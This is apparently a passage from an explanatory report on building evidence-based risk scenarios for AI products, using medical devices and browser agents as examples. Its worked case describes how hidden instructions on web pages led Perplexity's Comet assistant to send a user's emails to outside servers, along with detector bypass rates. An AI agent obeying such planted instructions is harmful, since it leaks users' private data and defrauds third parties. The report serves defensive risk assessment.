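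*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 went through 510(k). These devices relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 137 had also gone through 510(k). Only 91 of the predicates were on the FDA's list of AI devices. For the other 50, companies had compared an AI product to a device that didn't appear to use AI.

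According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a new device's equivalence to an older one, called its predicate, supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as the old one. If the old device misses small tumours, the new one may miss them too. The paper cites an estimate that about 4.3 per cent of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled, though this covers medical devices in general.

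A comparison may also be the main evidence that a device is safe, because the 510(k) procedure doesn't require companies to test new devices on patients first (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Before authorisation, companies had tested only three of them to see whether they improved patients' health.

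Small differences between systems can add up. One program might measure a lump in the lung after a doctor has marked it on a scan. A second might find the lumps by itself, and a third might use them to decide which patients' scans a doctor should read first. Each program resembles the one before. But a doctor can easily check a wrong measurement from the first program, while a mistake by the third could leave a woman with lung cancer waiting weeks for a doctor to read her scan. Years of safe use of the first program would therefore be very weak evidence that the third is safe.

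Something like this happens with medical devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered this a safety concern. The EU's code probably prevents such long chains of AI models, because a newer model has to complete the full assessment before it can serve as a reference.

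It is less clear how much harm the chains have caused. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one. But the researchers didn't compare devices that had close predicates with devices that had distant ones, so these figures can't show whether poor comparisons led to recalls.

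Many of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of software-only products. The most common type of problem reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them. A hospital comparing two devices should therefore consider whether its staff will use the new one the same way, as well as whether the algorithms are similar.

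The FDA publishes a summary for each cleared device, and Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159. A hospital that wants to buy a program for detecting strokes can look up its predicate and check for recalls. If the older program was recalled because it missed strokes on blurred scans, the hospital should ask whether the new one uses the same method. A recall for an overheating battery in the older device's scanner isn't relevant to a program that runs on an ordinary computer.

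The summaries are less helpful for judging whether a device will work on a hospital's own patients. Only 49 of the 168 gave both sensitivity and specificity, and only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

### Questions to ask before relying on a comparison

1. What exactly went wrong in the first system, and what evidence is there of the cause?
2. Does the second system share that cause, in the version people now use?
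3. Has any other system with the same feature avoided the failure?
4. Which tools, permissions or safeguards could prevent the failure or make it worse, and has anyone tested them?
5. Would the second system's users notice the mistake as often as the first system's users did?
6. If the comparison runs through several systems, how different are the first and the last?
7. Does the comparison support a warning that the system may fail, or is someone using it to argue that the system is safe?

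## How is the evidence combined into a risk scenario?

To build a risk scenario, an analyst chooses a possible harm, works out the steps that would lead to it, and looks for evidence for or against each step. The sources usually vary in quality, and many repeat one another. Working in a fixed order helps readers see which steps have evidence and which are guesses.

### The procedure

1. Fix the system and version. The analyst writes down the product, the version or date, the kind of user and the settings. Between 2021 and 2023 GitHub Copilot got better at avoiding some security mistakes and worse at avoiding others, so an undated scenario about it could be wrong in either direction.
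2. Collect the sources and save a dated copy of each, because companies edit their pages. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked to in the AI Agent Index.
3. Break the sources into single claims. For each one, record who first made it, when, and about which version. A news story from December may describe a test from August. A second person should check the list. When Staufer and colleagues did this, they had to settle discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields.
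4. List candidate scenarios. A set of risk categories, such as Sherman and Eisenberg's nine, reminds the analyst of kinds of harm that are easy to forget. A hazard method then helps to find the specific ways in which the product could cause them.
5. Judge whether each scenario applies. Matsumoto and Ema advise ranking scenarios by impact and likelihood, since nobody can deal with all of them. The analyst should keep a list of rejected scenarios with the reasons, so that someone who knows the product better can object.
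6. Record each mitigation next to the step it would stop, and note who says it exists and whether anyone has tested it. One mitigation is often not enough. In Matsumoto and Ema's example, a company guards against invented sales by checking the customer's credit, the delivery, the customer's inspection of the goods and the money still owed.
7. Mark the gaps, and phrase each as a question that someone could answer. "Does the assistant ask before it sends an email?" is more useful than "safeguards unclear".
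8. State a confidence level for each step. A chain of events can't be more likely than its least likely step, and it is usually much less likely. If each of three steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance of about 51 per cent.
9. Send the draft to the developer and ask for factual corrections by a set date. Only 23 per cent of companies replied in any form to Staufer and colleagues, so an analyst shouldn't take a lack of reply as agreement. A correction is also a claim, and it goes on the list with its source and date.

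### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analyzing hazards that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed for complex systems such as aircraft. It assumes that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the people and machines controlling a process give the wrong commands or lack the information to give the right ones. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the safety-engineering techniques that analysts could adapt to AI.

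The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as stolen money, and the conditions that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The analyst then asks how each control action in the diagram could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for a browser agent that buys train tickets and is supposed to get the user's approval before it pays.

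| How the control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when it should | The agent pays without asking |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The user approves a payment to a fake ticket site |
| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The user approves the price before the agent adds a seat reservation |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Approval for one trip also covers every later trip |

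In the last stage, the analyst works out what could cause each of these. For instance, the user might approve a payment to the fake site because the approval box shows the price but not the seller's name.

STPA suits outsiders because they can draw a rough diagram from a manual or a demonstration video, without knowing how the model works. But the diagram may leave out a safeguard that the developer hasn't mentioned, and the method produces many scenarios without showing which are likely.

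### How to treat silence

Staufer and colleagues used three labels where they had nothing to report about an agent. "None found" means they found no public information, "none" means they confirmed the thing doesn't exist, and "not applicable" means the question makes no sense for that agent.

Their entry for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, shows why the labels matter. At the end of 2025 they had found no third-party testing of it. Two months later, Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) revealed that the security company, hired by Perplexity, had audited the browser in April 2025, before its launch. The label "none found" had been correct because it described only the results of their search, whereas "none" would have been false.

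Some ratings give companies no credit for practices they don't document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, and gave a company 0 per cent on any criterion its policy didn't mention. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0 per cent, although some of the companies may have one without mentioning it in their policies.

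Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that their criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. The policies are supposed to let outsiders hold companies to account, and outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never published. Another argument is that without a penalty for silence, a company with a bad test result would do best to hide it, and companies that admitted their problems would look worse than those that kept quiet.

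The main objection to such a score is that it may not reflect what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but sparse documents may score lower than one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They also read only the policies, so a company gets no credit for a safety practice described in a research paper. They gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other kinds of evidence, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20.

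Penalising companies for leaving things out of their documentation may also encourage them to write more without changing what they do. xAI's policy promised to share evaluation results, but according to Stelling and colleagues, the company released Grok 4 without a model card.

A risk scenario shouldn't treat a safeguard as absent just because public documentation doesn't mention it. The scenario describes what could happen, and an unpublished safeguard works as well as a published one. The analyst should write "no public evidence that anything stops this step" instead of "nothing stops this step". Giving no credit for undocumented safeguards is reasonable in a rating of what companies have publicly committed to. A buyer still shouldn't rely on a safeguard that may not exist. If a clinic can't tell from public documentation whether a chatbot blocks questions about doses, it should ask the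 supplier and plan as though the chatbot doesn't block them.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

Many web pages about a product repeat a single statement from its developer. In November 2025, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) reported that a detector Perplexity had built to spot hostile instructions in web pages got an F1 score of 90.4 per cent on a test the researchers had designed. AINews' *How BrowseSafe detects prompt injection threats in AI browser agents* gave the score as about 0.91. The Decoder called it a "detection rate of 91 percent" and concluded that nearly 10 per cent of attacks got through. An analyst who found all three pages would still have only one measurement, and it came from the company that made the detector.

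The number had also changed its meaning. An F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a detector catches 84 per cent of attacks and 98 per cent of its alarms are correct, its F1 score is about 90 per cent, but it misses 16 per cent of attacks. Going back to the original source therefore protects against mistaking an F1 score for the share of attacks caught, as well as against double counting.

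Odds show how much damage double counting can do. Odds of 2 to 1 mean that something is twice as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 67 per cent. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a hostile web page can make the current version of a browser agent leak a user's emails. The numbers in this example are invented.

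| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, from similar agents | | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| An outside tester makes the attack work | 6 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The developer announces that it has fixed the flaw | 1/3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three news sites repeat the announcement | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The news stories have a ratio of 1 because the sites would have repeated the press release whether or not the fix worked. An analyst who treated each story as new evidence would multiply by 1/3 three more times, get a probability of about 7 per cent, and might drop a scenario that is more likely than not to be real.

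A second test that finds the same flaw is new evidence, but it should count for less if the testers used the same method on the same version.

The same arithmetic applies when a company says nothing about outside testing. Suppose 60 of every 100 companies that have had an outside test keep it private, while companies with no test have nothing to publish (again, invented numbers). Silence then multiplies the odds that there was no test by 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7. If the odds were even to begin with, the probability of no test rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. Silence about testing is the norm among the agents in the AI Agent Index, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

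Analysts rarely have good data for these ratios. They can still use the calculation to find which piece of evidence a conclusion depends on, but they shouldn't report the final percentage as a measurement.

### A worked case: Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity launched Comet in July 2025. Its built-in assistant can read the page on the screen, search the user's browsing history and operate websites much as a person would. This scenario covers an ordinary user who is logged in to her email and using the desktop version in early December 2026.

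Going through the risk categories and the control actions produces several candidate scenarios, including theft of private data and purchases the user didn't want. Another concerns Perplexity itself. At the end of November 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reported a class action over Comet's setting for access to browsing history. According to Slashdot's *Perplexity Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Comet Browser's Privacy Lapse* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Comet sends Perplexity the full address of every page a user visits, even when the user has turned the setting off and never opened the assistant. Slashdot's article is a repost of Chen's, so the two count as one source. The allegation is unproven and doesn't involve hostile web pages, so it needs its own scenario.

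The case here is data theft through prompt injection, with the instructions hidden in web content.

In its April 2025 audit, before the launch, Trail of Bits got Comet's assistant to send emails from a user's Gmail account to an outside server. The user only had to ask for a summary of a hostile page. In August, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave its model the text of a web page without separating it from the user's request. In October they published a similar weakness involving text too faint for a person to notice, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

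Two security companies found related problems. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) reports that LayerX showed that a malicious link could give an attacker data from connected services such as email and calendars. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden instructions could make Comet display links to scam sites. Perplexity later reassessed ActiveFence's report and raised its classification.

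Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Willison's *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) all describe Brave's August finding, so they and Brave's own post count as one test.

All the testers had some interest in the result. Perplexity paid Trail of Bits, Brave competes with Perplexity, and LayerX and ActiveFence sell security products. But Trail of Bits had no obvious reason to make its client look bad, and it found the most serious problem, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole set of findings.

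**What Perplexity has said and done.** Kyle Polley, Perplexity's head of security, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave published its finding about a month after the launch. Perplexity may well have blocked the attacks from the audit without removing the weakness behind them. *Building Browser Agents* points out that defences that rely on detecting attacks usually make them less likely to succeed but don't rule out whole classes of attack. Perplexity has since acknowledged some flaws and said it deployed fixes, according to UNU's *Perplexity Comet an enterprise security perspective on the latest AI browser*.

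eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that Comet uses the BrowseSafe detector. Researchers at the security company Lasso used standard techniques and got past the detector in 36 per cent of their attempts. They tested the detector that Perplexity had released to the public, so another layer of Comet's defences might have stopped some of these attacks.

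The sources disagree about whether Comet asks before it acts. Staufer and colleagues wrote that it proceeds by itself once the user gives it a task. But Evoke Security (2025), summarising Perplexity's stated defences, wrote that Comet asks the user to confirm before it sends an email, changes a calendar or places an order. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* adds that a side panel shows each step as the assistant takes it. An update may have changed Comet's behaviour, or Comet may not have behaved as Perplexity described. Anyone with Comet could check by asking it to send an email to their own address.

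Even if the confirmation works, it may not prevent this theft. In the audit, the assistant leaked the emails by passing their text to a website, not by sending a new email. A safeguard that covers only emails, calendars and orders would not apply to that.

Opera Neon, another agent, has had vulnerabilities similar to Comet's, so the problem is less likely to be a simple programming error specific to Perplexity. Opera Neon and ChatGPT Agent both let users watch critical actions as they happen, so a user may be able to interrupt a theft. Staufer and colleagues found nothing for Comet comparable to the safety tests in ChatGPT Agent's system card.

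In June 2026, Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that LayerX had tested six AI browser tools with another kind of deceptive page and got private data from all of them. OpenAI fixed the flaw in its Atlas browser, while Perplexity reportedly closed the report without a fix. LayerX's results suggest that at least one route to a user's data was still open well after the 2025 repairs. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack that affects both Comet and Opera Neon. This attack requires a malicious browser extension, so it belongs in a separate scenario with a different first step.

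The 2025 findings were all demonstrations by researchers, and they left open whether anyone planted such instructions on real websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely answers this. The team, several of whom work for Perplexity, collected pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They built a test set with 32,187 pages containing hostile or manipulative instructions that someone had really put online. Some of these instructions were meant only to change the agent's preferences, not to steal anything. The number doesn't measure how often a user meets such a page, because the researchers started from pages that already looked suspicious.

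Chen and colleagues then gave the instructions to seven AI models in a closed test environment. The original wording succeeded in 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. When an automated attacker could revise the wording and try up to 64 times, it succeeded in 31 per cent of tasks against the most resistant model and 95 per cent against the least resistant. A user who comes across an old attack by chance is therefore in much less danger than one targeted by a persistent attacker. These rates don't apply directly to Comet, which has defences around its model.

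They also found that spotting an attack and resisting it are different abilities. In 74 per cent of cases where a model obeyed hostile instructions, the same model had recognised the page as an attack when asked to classify it. A high detection score is therefore reassuring only if the browser blocks the page or stops the task when the detector flags an attack.

In the finished scenario, an accountant at a small firm is using Comet while logged in to her work email. She opens a forum about tax rules and asks the assistant to summarise a long discussion. One comment contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them, opens her inbox and sends a client's unpaid invoice to the attacker's website. She sees only a normal summary. A week later the client receives a convincing copy of the invoice with a different bank account, and pays it.

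| Step | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants instructions on a page she might read | Chen and colleagues collected thousands of real examples, with various aims | High |
| Comet's detector misses them | Lasso got past the public version; Perplexity may have improved it since | Medium |
| The assistant obeys and opens her email | Trail of Bits showed this in 2025; Horne reports a related flaw that Perplexity left unfixed | Medium |
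| No safeguard stops the data from leaving | Accounts of Comet's confirmations conflict, and they may not cover this route | Low |
| The attacker uses the invoice to defraud the client | Inferred from how invoice fraud works | Low |

Confidence is high that such a theft was possible before launch and medium that some version of it was still possible in December 2026. No source supports an estimate of how often it happens. Four gaps remain:

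- Which Comet release fixed which of the reported flaws?
- Does Comet ask before it passes private text to an unfamiliar website?
- Does it use the stronger detector that Chen and colleagues built in 2026, and what does it do after an alarm?
- How many people use the assistant while logged in to their email?

Perplexity could answer all four questions and should get the draft before publication. A published test of the current version against attackers who can revise their instructions would change the confidence levels most. In the meantime, the accountant's firm can tell staff to use Comet only in a profile that isn't logged in to email, which would stop the scenario at its third step.

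### Turning scenarios into scores

A buyer comparing ten products may want something shorter than ten sets of scenarios. Sherman and Eisenberg discuss three ways to summarize them and object to all three.

In the yes-or-no table from their risk profiles, Comet and ChatGPT Agent would both get "yes" twice under security, once for the risk and once for the mitigation, even though a user has more chances to stop ChatGPT Agent. Sherman and Eisenberg object that such a table treats all risks as equally likely and serious. In their example, a remote possibility that a language model will start acquiring resources for itself gets as much weight as the immediate danger that it will bring racial stereotypes into hiring decisions.

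Counting the scenarios that apply to each product has the same fault, and the count also depends on how the analyst divides them. If the analyst writes separate scenarios for stolen emails, stolen calendars and stolen passwords, a browser looks three times as dangerous as it would with a single scenario for stolen data. Dividing by the number of risks considered doesn't help, because the analyst chose that number too.

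Multiplying probability by severity deals with the problem of equal weights:

expected harm = probability × severity

As an invented example, suppose that each year one Comet user in 1,000 loses £2,000 to data theft, and one in ten loses £20 because the assistant books the wrong ticket. The expected harm from each is £2 per user, but a small firm could easily absorb the cost of the wrong tickets and might not survive several thefts.

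Sherman and Eisenberg object that without data on actual harms, the numbers come from the analyst's own judgment, so the score mostly reflects the analyst's biases. In the Comet case, for example, if the yearly chance of theft could be anything from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the expected harm is between £20 and 2p per user.

Published scores can hide this uncertainty. Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* gives Comet an overall score of 4.11, with 7.24 for attack surface, 5.5 for blast radius (how far the damage could spread) and 4 for defence controls. The overall score isn't the average of the other three, which would be 5.58, so a reader has to understand the formula before comparing two products. The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the public evidence on Comet can support. The accountant's firm would learn more by checking whether the browser asks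 the user before it shares private text.

Touzet and colleagues nevertheless argue that scenarios without any estimate of likelihood and harm can't support decisions, because people have to weigh risks against costs and benefits. The UK's National Risk Register takes a middle course by placing threats on a grid of broad likelihood and impact categories.

Sherman and Eisenberg chose the yes-or-no table for their profiles because they considered it more conservative. They hoped a later method would let people apply their own weights openly. An analyst can get close to this by publishing a range for the probability and severity of each scenario in a spreadsheet that readers can change. A law firm could then give stolen emails far more weight than a student would when using Comet to look for concert tickets.

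## Can AI tools collect the documents and draft the scenarios?

AI tools can find public information that experienced researchers miss, but they also return irrelevant material that someone has to remove. They can suggest scenarios within seconds, though the main studies counted the harms the tools helped people think of and didn't check whether those harms ever happened.

In 2023, Sherman and Eisenberg expected AI to help gather and condense the information for risk profiles. They thought buyers might be able to get accurate assessments without an expert once models invented fewer facts. To make that possible, a tool would need to find the documents, extract facts from them and propose scenarios.

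### Finding documents

Wan and colleagues compared an AI agent with human researchers while compiling the 2025 Transparency Index. Six companies hadn't written their own reports, so the team searched for the information and had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 do the same search separately.

For each of the 100 indicators, the agent received a definition, the scoring criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten searches, limited to the company's own website and its pages on sites such as GitHub, and could open PDFs such as model cards. It then listed the evidence with links, noted what was missing and suggested a score, which the researchers didn't use.

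On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found for 8.

| What the indicators cover | Indicators where the agent missed something | Indicators where the agent found something extra |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the model | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its tests | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| What happens after release | 2.7 | 8.7 |
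| All 100 | 8 | 13 |

Wan and colleagues think the agent did well on information about the period after release because such information is scattered across many pages. Facts about how a company built its model tend to be in a few long documents that need careful reading. An analyst could therefore have an agent look for a product's usage rules and customers, but should still read the system card in full.

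The comparison doesn't show how complete either search was, because it can't include information that both missed. Also, the people who judged the agent's findings came from the team it was compared with.

Staufer and colleagues used AI at an earlier stage, to find products that might belong in the AI Agent Index. They asked research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google questions such as which AI agents were the most significant, and got 95 candidates. People then applied the inclusion criteria, and the final index covered 30. The questions were much broader than the criteria, so the other candidates weren't necessarily mistakes.

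The researchers also checked the candidates against three existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese AI, in case the search had overlooked products because of language. They do not report how many suitable agents the AI tools missed.

### Extracting facts

Deciding whether a page answers a question is harder than finding the page. Most mistakes by the human researchers for the Transparency Index came from overlooking relevant material. The agent also overlooked relevant material, and it put forward material that looked relevant but wasn't. Its answers were much longer than the researchers' notes, so there was more to check.

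Suppose an indicator covers whether a company has tested how well its safeguards work, and the agent returns a real blog post that describes the safeguards in detail but doesn't contain a test. Wan and colleagues found that spotting such errors often took deep knowledge of the subject, so they reviewed every item themselves. They don't report how many of the agent's findings were irrelevant.

For the AI Agent Index, people filled in the fields first and GPT-5.2 then looked for errors. The model searched for official sources on each field, wrote its own version of the entry and rated its confidence. A researcher compared the two versions and checked every source.

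The instructions told GPT-5.2 to ignore the company's other products. They also told it to set aside most information about the underlying model, as the human researchers had done.

Staufer and colleagues don't report GPT-5.2's error rate or how many corrections it led to. The 37 discrepancies they settled came from human review. GPT-5.2 was also given the existing entry before it searched, which may have made it more likely to agree. The Transparency Index's agent worked separately from the researchers, so its disagreements with them are more informative. An analyst who wants a second opinion from an AI tool should not show it the first answer.

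### Proposing scenarios

Most tools for this job are meant to help developers think about harm before release. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes their purpose as guiding the analysis with realistic examples and widening the range of consequences people consider, which is a more modest aim than replacing the expert.

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, present a tool that builds a grid from a short description of an AI system. Each row is a person or group the system could affect, which a language model suggests, and each column is a way the system could go wrong. For every cell, the tool writes the start of a short story ("imagine you are" this person), and a language model and paid online workers complete it with a possible harm. Part of the grid for a sepsis alert might look like this (the examples are invented):

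| Person | The alert goes off for a patient without sepsis | The alert misses a patient with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Takes antibiotics they don't need | Gets treatment hours late |
| Nurse | Leaves another patient to check on this one | Gets the blame for relying on the system |
| Patient's daughter | Misses a night's work to sit by the bed | Cares for a parent who never fully recovers |

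Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on five imaginary systems, including one for hiring and one for diagnosing disease, and collected 4,113 harms. GPT-3 and the 98 online workers came up with similar numbers of distinct harms, but the types differed. Together they produced a more varied list than either alone. An analyst who asks only a model may therefore miss harms that ordinary people would think of, although GPT-3 is now an old model.

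Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms they believed they wouldn't have thought of. They disagreed about whether people should see the tool's list at the start or only after making their own. They also pointed out that people using the tool have to review harms instead of thinking them up. The study produced about 820 harms per system, which would take almost 14 hours to read at one a minute.

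In early trials, the researchers also found that unless they specified what happens after the AI makes a decision, GPT-3 and the online workers tended to describe bad ways of using the system instead of the harm that followed. This matters for outsiders because a product page may explain that software flags toxic emails without mentioning that the employee's manager gets a notification. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) complain in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* that the AHA! paper gives little insight into how the tool works, and they built their own version for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

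*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that works inside the program where someone writes a prompt for a new AI application. It converts the prompt and news articles from the AI Incident Database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then shows the articles closest in meaning to the prompt. A language model then suggests uses of the application, the people each use could affect and the harms they might suffer. The user can edit all of these suggestions.

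The researchers tested Farsight on 42 people recruited at Google. Each person first listed, without help, the possible harms of an email summariser. They next assessed a detector of toxic text using either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and then listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms the second time, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the written guide listed about as many as before.

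The tools also changed how people looked for harms. Most participants had started with ways the AI could fail, but afterwards more of them started with who would use it and for what. For the toxicity detector, Farsight sometimes suggested that a personnel department might use it to screen job applicants, who could then be unfairly rejected. From this, one participant reasoned that the detector would reject people from under-represented groups more often, undermining the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

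It is unclear whether the extra harms were any good. Seven raters, four of whom wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and the averages didn't change significantly. But the raters agreed so little with one another that their ratings could easily miss a real change in quality. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

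Participants liked the news articles less than Farsight's other features, and some thought the articles had little to do with their prompt. When the tool showed an article about bias in software that detects emotion in text, some people saw that a toxicity detector could have the same problem, while others ignored the article. RiskLens, the later tool that matches incidents to products by their features, is designed to make such links easier to see.

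According to Tang and colleagues, ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. The sorting is useful because the Act's rules depend heavily on how a technology is used. The same face-analysis software could unlock a phone or help choose job applicants, and the Act treats the second use much more strictly. But a legal category doesn't measure how likely harm is. The Act doesn't list browser assistants such as Comet as high-risk, yet the accountant's client could still lose money to a fake invoice.

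RiskRAG drafts risk reports from model cards and past incidents. Since developers write the model cards, a weakness they leave out may also be missing from the report, unless an incident has exposed it.

More recent tools have used newer models, but not the newest. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to suggest risks and a version of GPT-4o, the model behind RiskLens, to search the web for related incidents. Both models are far weaker than those available in December 2026, so these studies probably underestimate how detailed and plausible an AI-written scenario can now be. The added detail and plausibility could make scenarios harder to check, because one with no evidence may read as well as one with a lot.

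### Invented sources

A language model can cite a document that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. Both indexes used prompts requesting links to the evidence, and people reviewed the results, but neither index reports how often its tool made up a source. The false positives that Wan and colleagues describe were irrelevant material, which a check for dead links wouldn't catch.

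An analyst can ask the tool to copy the exact sentence that supports each claim, then search the page for that sentence. If the sentence is there, the analyst still has to confirm that it refers to the right product and version.

### Generic scenarios

To prevent vague answers, the 2026 brainstorming tool gives GPT-4.1 an example of a bad answer, "Creates bias in the system", and a good one, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". The good answer is easier to test, but it isn't evidence. The prompt's only information about the AI is a description of how someone will use it, so the model would have to get the detail about names from its general knowledge. A buyer could mistake that detail for a finding about the product.

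The prompt also limits each risk description to fewer than ten words, which is too short for a whole scenario. For example, it leaves no room to say whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications, even though that could determine whether anyone loses a job.

To spot a generic scenario, an analyst can replace the product's name with a competitor's. If every sentence is still equally well supported, the scenario describes a type of product, and the analyst needs to find out whether the original product has the weakness.

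A tool can also produce scenarios that are specific but nearly all concern the same kind of harm. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) treats the quality of AI-generated descriptions of harms and their spread across categories as separate questions. Asking for scenarios one category at a time should help the tool cover more kinds of harm.

### Vendor claims repeated as fact

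Wan and colleagues' agent could search only pages the companies controlled. This suited an index of what companies disclose, but an analyst who applied the same restriction to a risk profile would collect the developer's claims without any of the evidence against them.

Staufer and colleagues' entry for Claude Code cites Anthropic's statement that its web crawlers follow website owners' instructions about which pages to leave alone. It also cites independent reports of very heavy crawling that, in some cases, appeared to ignore the owners' wishes until new instructions took effect. A tool that searched only Anthropic's website would probably have recorded just the company's statement.

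The tool should also search outside the supplier's website, and write "the supplier says the chatbot blocks questions about doses" instead of "the chatbot blocks questions about doses". A supplier could also hide instructions in its web pages for AI tools to describe the product favourably, as attackers do with AI browsers.

### A model assessing its own developer's product

The Transparency Index provides a small test of this problem, because the agent ran on Claude 4 and Claude 4 was one of the six models it researched. For Anthropic, the agent missed information on 9 indicators and found extra information on 13. The averages for the other five companies were 7.8 and 13, so there is no sign that it searched harder for Anthropic, but one company is too few to reveal a small bias. GPT-5.2 likewise checked the AI Agent Index's entries on OpenAI products such as ChatGPT Agent and Codex, but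 Staufer and colleagues don't report those results separately.

Favouritism is probably a greater danger when a model has to make a judgement, such as whether a safeguard is adequate or how serious a harm would be. An analyst can check for it by giving the same documents to another company's model, or by changing the developer's name in the documents and asking the first model again. If the model's rating of a safeguard changes with the name, the analyst shouldn't rely on either rating.

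## How accurate are risk scenarios written by outsiders?

Nobody appears to have measured how often outsiders' risk scenarios come true. The closest studies compare the harms that experts write about with the harms that reach the news, or measure whether experts agree with each other. Later evidence has tested a few outsiders' accounts, as the leaked predictions did for PredPol. The most disputed case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Outsiders correctly described some of its results but made mistakes about parts of its formula.

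### Two measures of accuracy

Accuracy could mean that most of the scenarios happen, or that the list includes most of the harms that happen:

hit rate = scenarios that happened ÷ scenarios written

coverage = harms that the scenarios foresaw ÷ harms that happened

Suppose an analyst writes 20 scenarios for a pharmacy chain's chatbot. Over two years, five of them happen, and so do five harms the analyst didn't list. The hit rate, or share of scenarios that happened, is 25 per cent, and the coverage, or share of harms that were on the list, is 50 per cent. If the analyst had added 80 far-fetched scenarios and two of them had matched the missed harms, coverage would have risen to 70 per cent, but the hit rate would have fallen to 7 per cent. An analyst can easily raise either figure by writing a worse list, so neither is enough on its own to judge accuracy.

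A low hit rate can be reasonable. A fatal overdose with a one-in-20 chance of happening is worth writing down, although it probably won't happen. Analysts who give a probability for each scenario can use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the scenario happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the overdose doesn't happen, a forecast of 5 per cent adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a forecast of 90 per cent adds 0.81.

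A useful warning can look like a mistake if someone acts on it. For example, if a pharmacy reads a scenario in which its AI system's advice leads to an overdose, and prevents this by blocking questions about doses, the scenario is counted as a wrong prediction.

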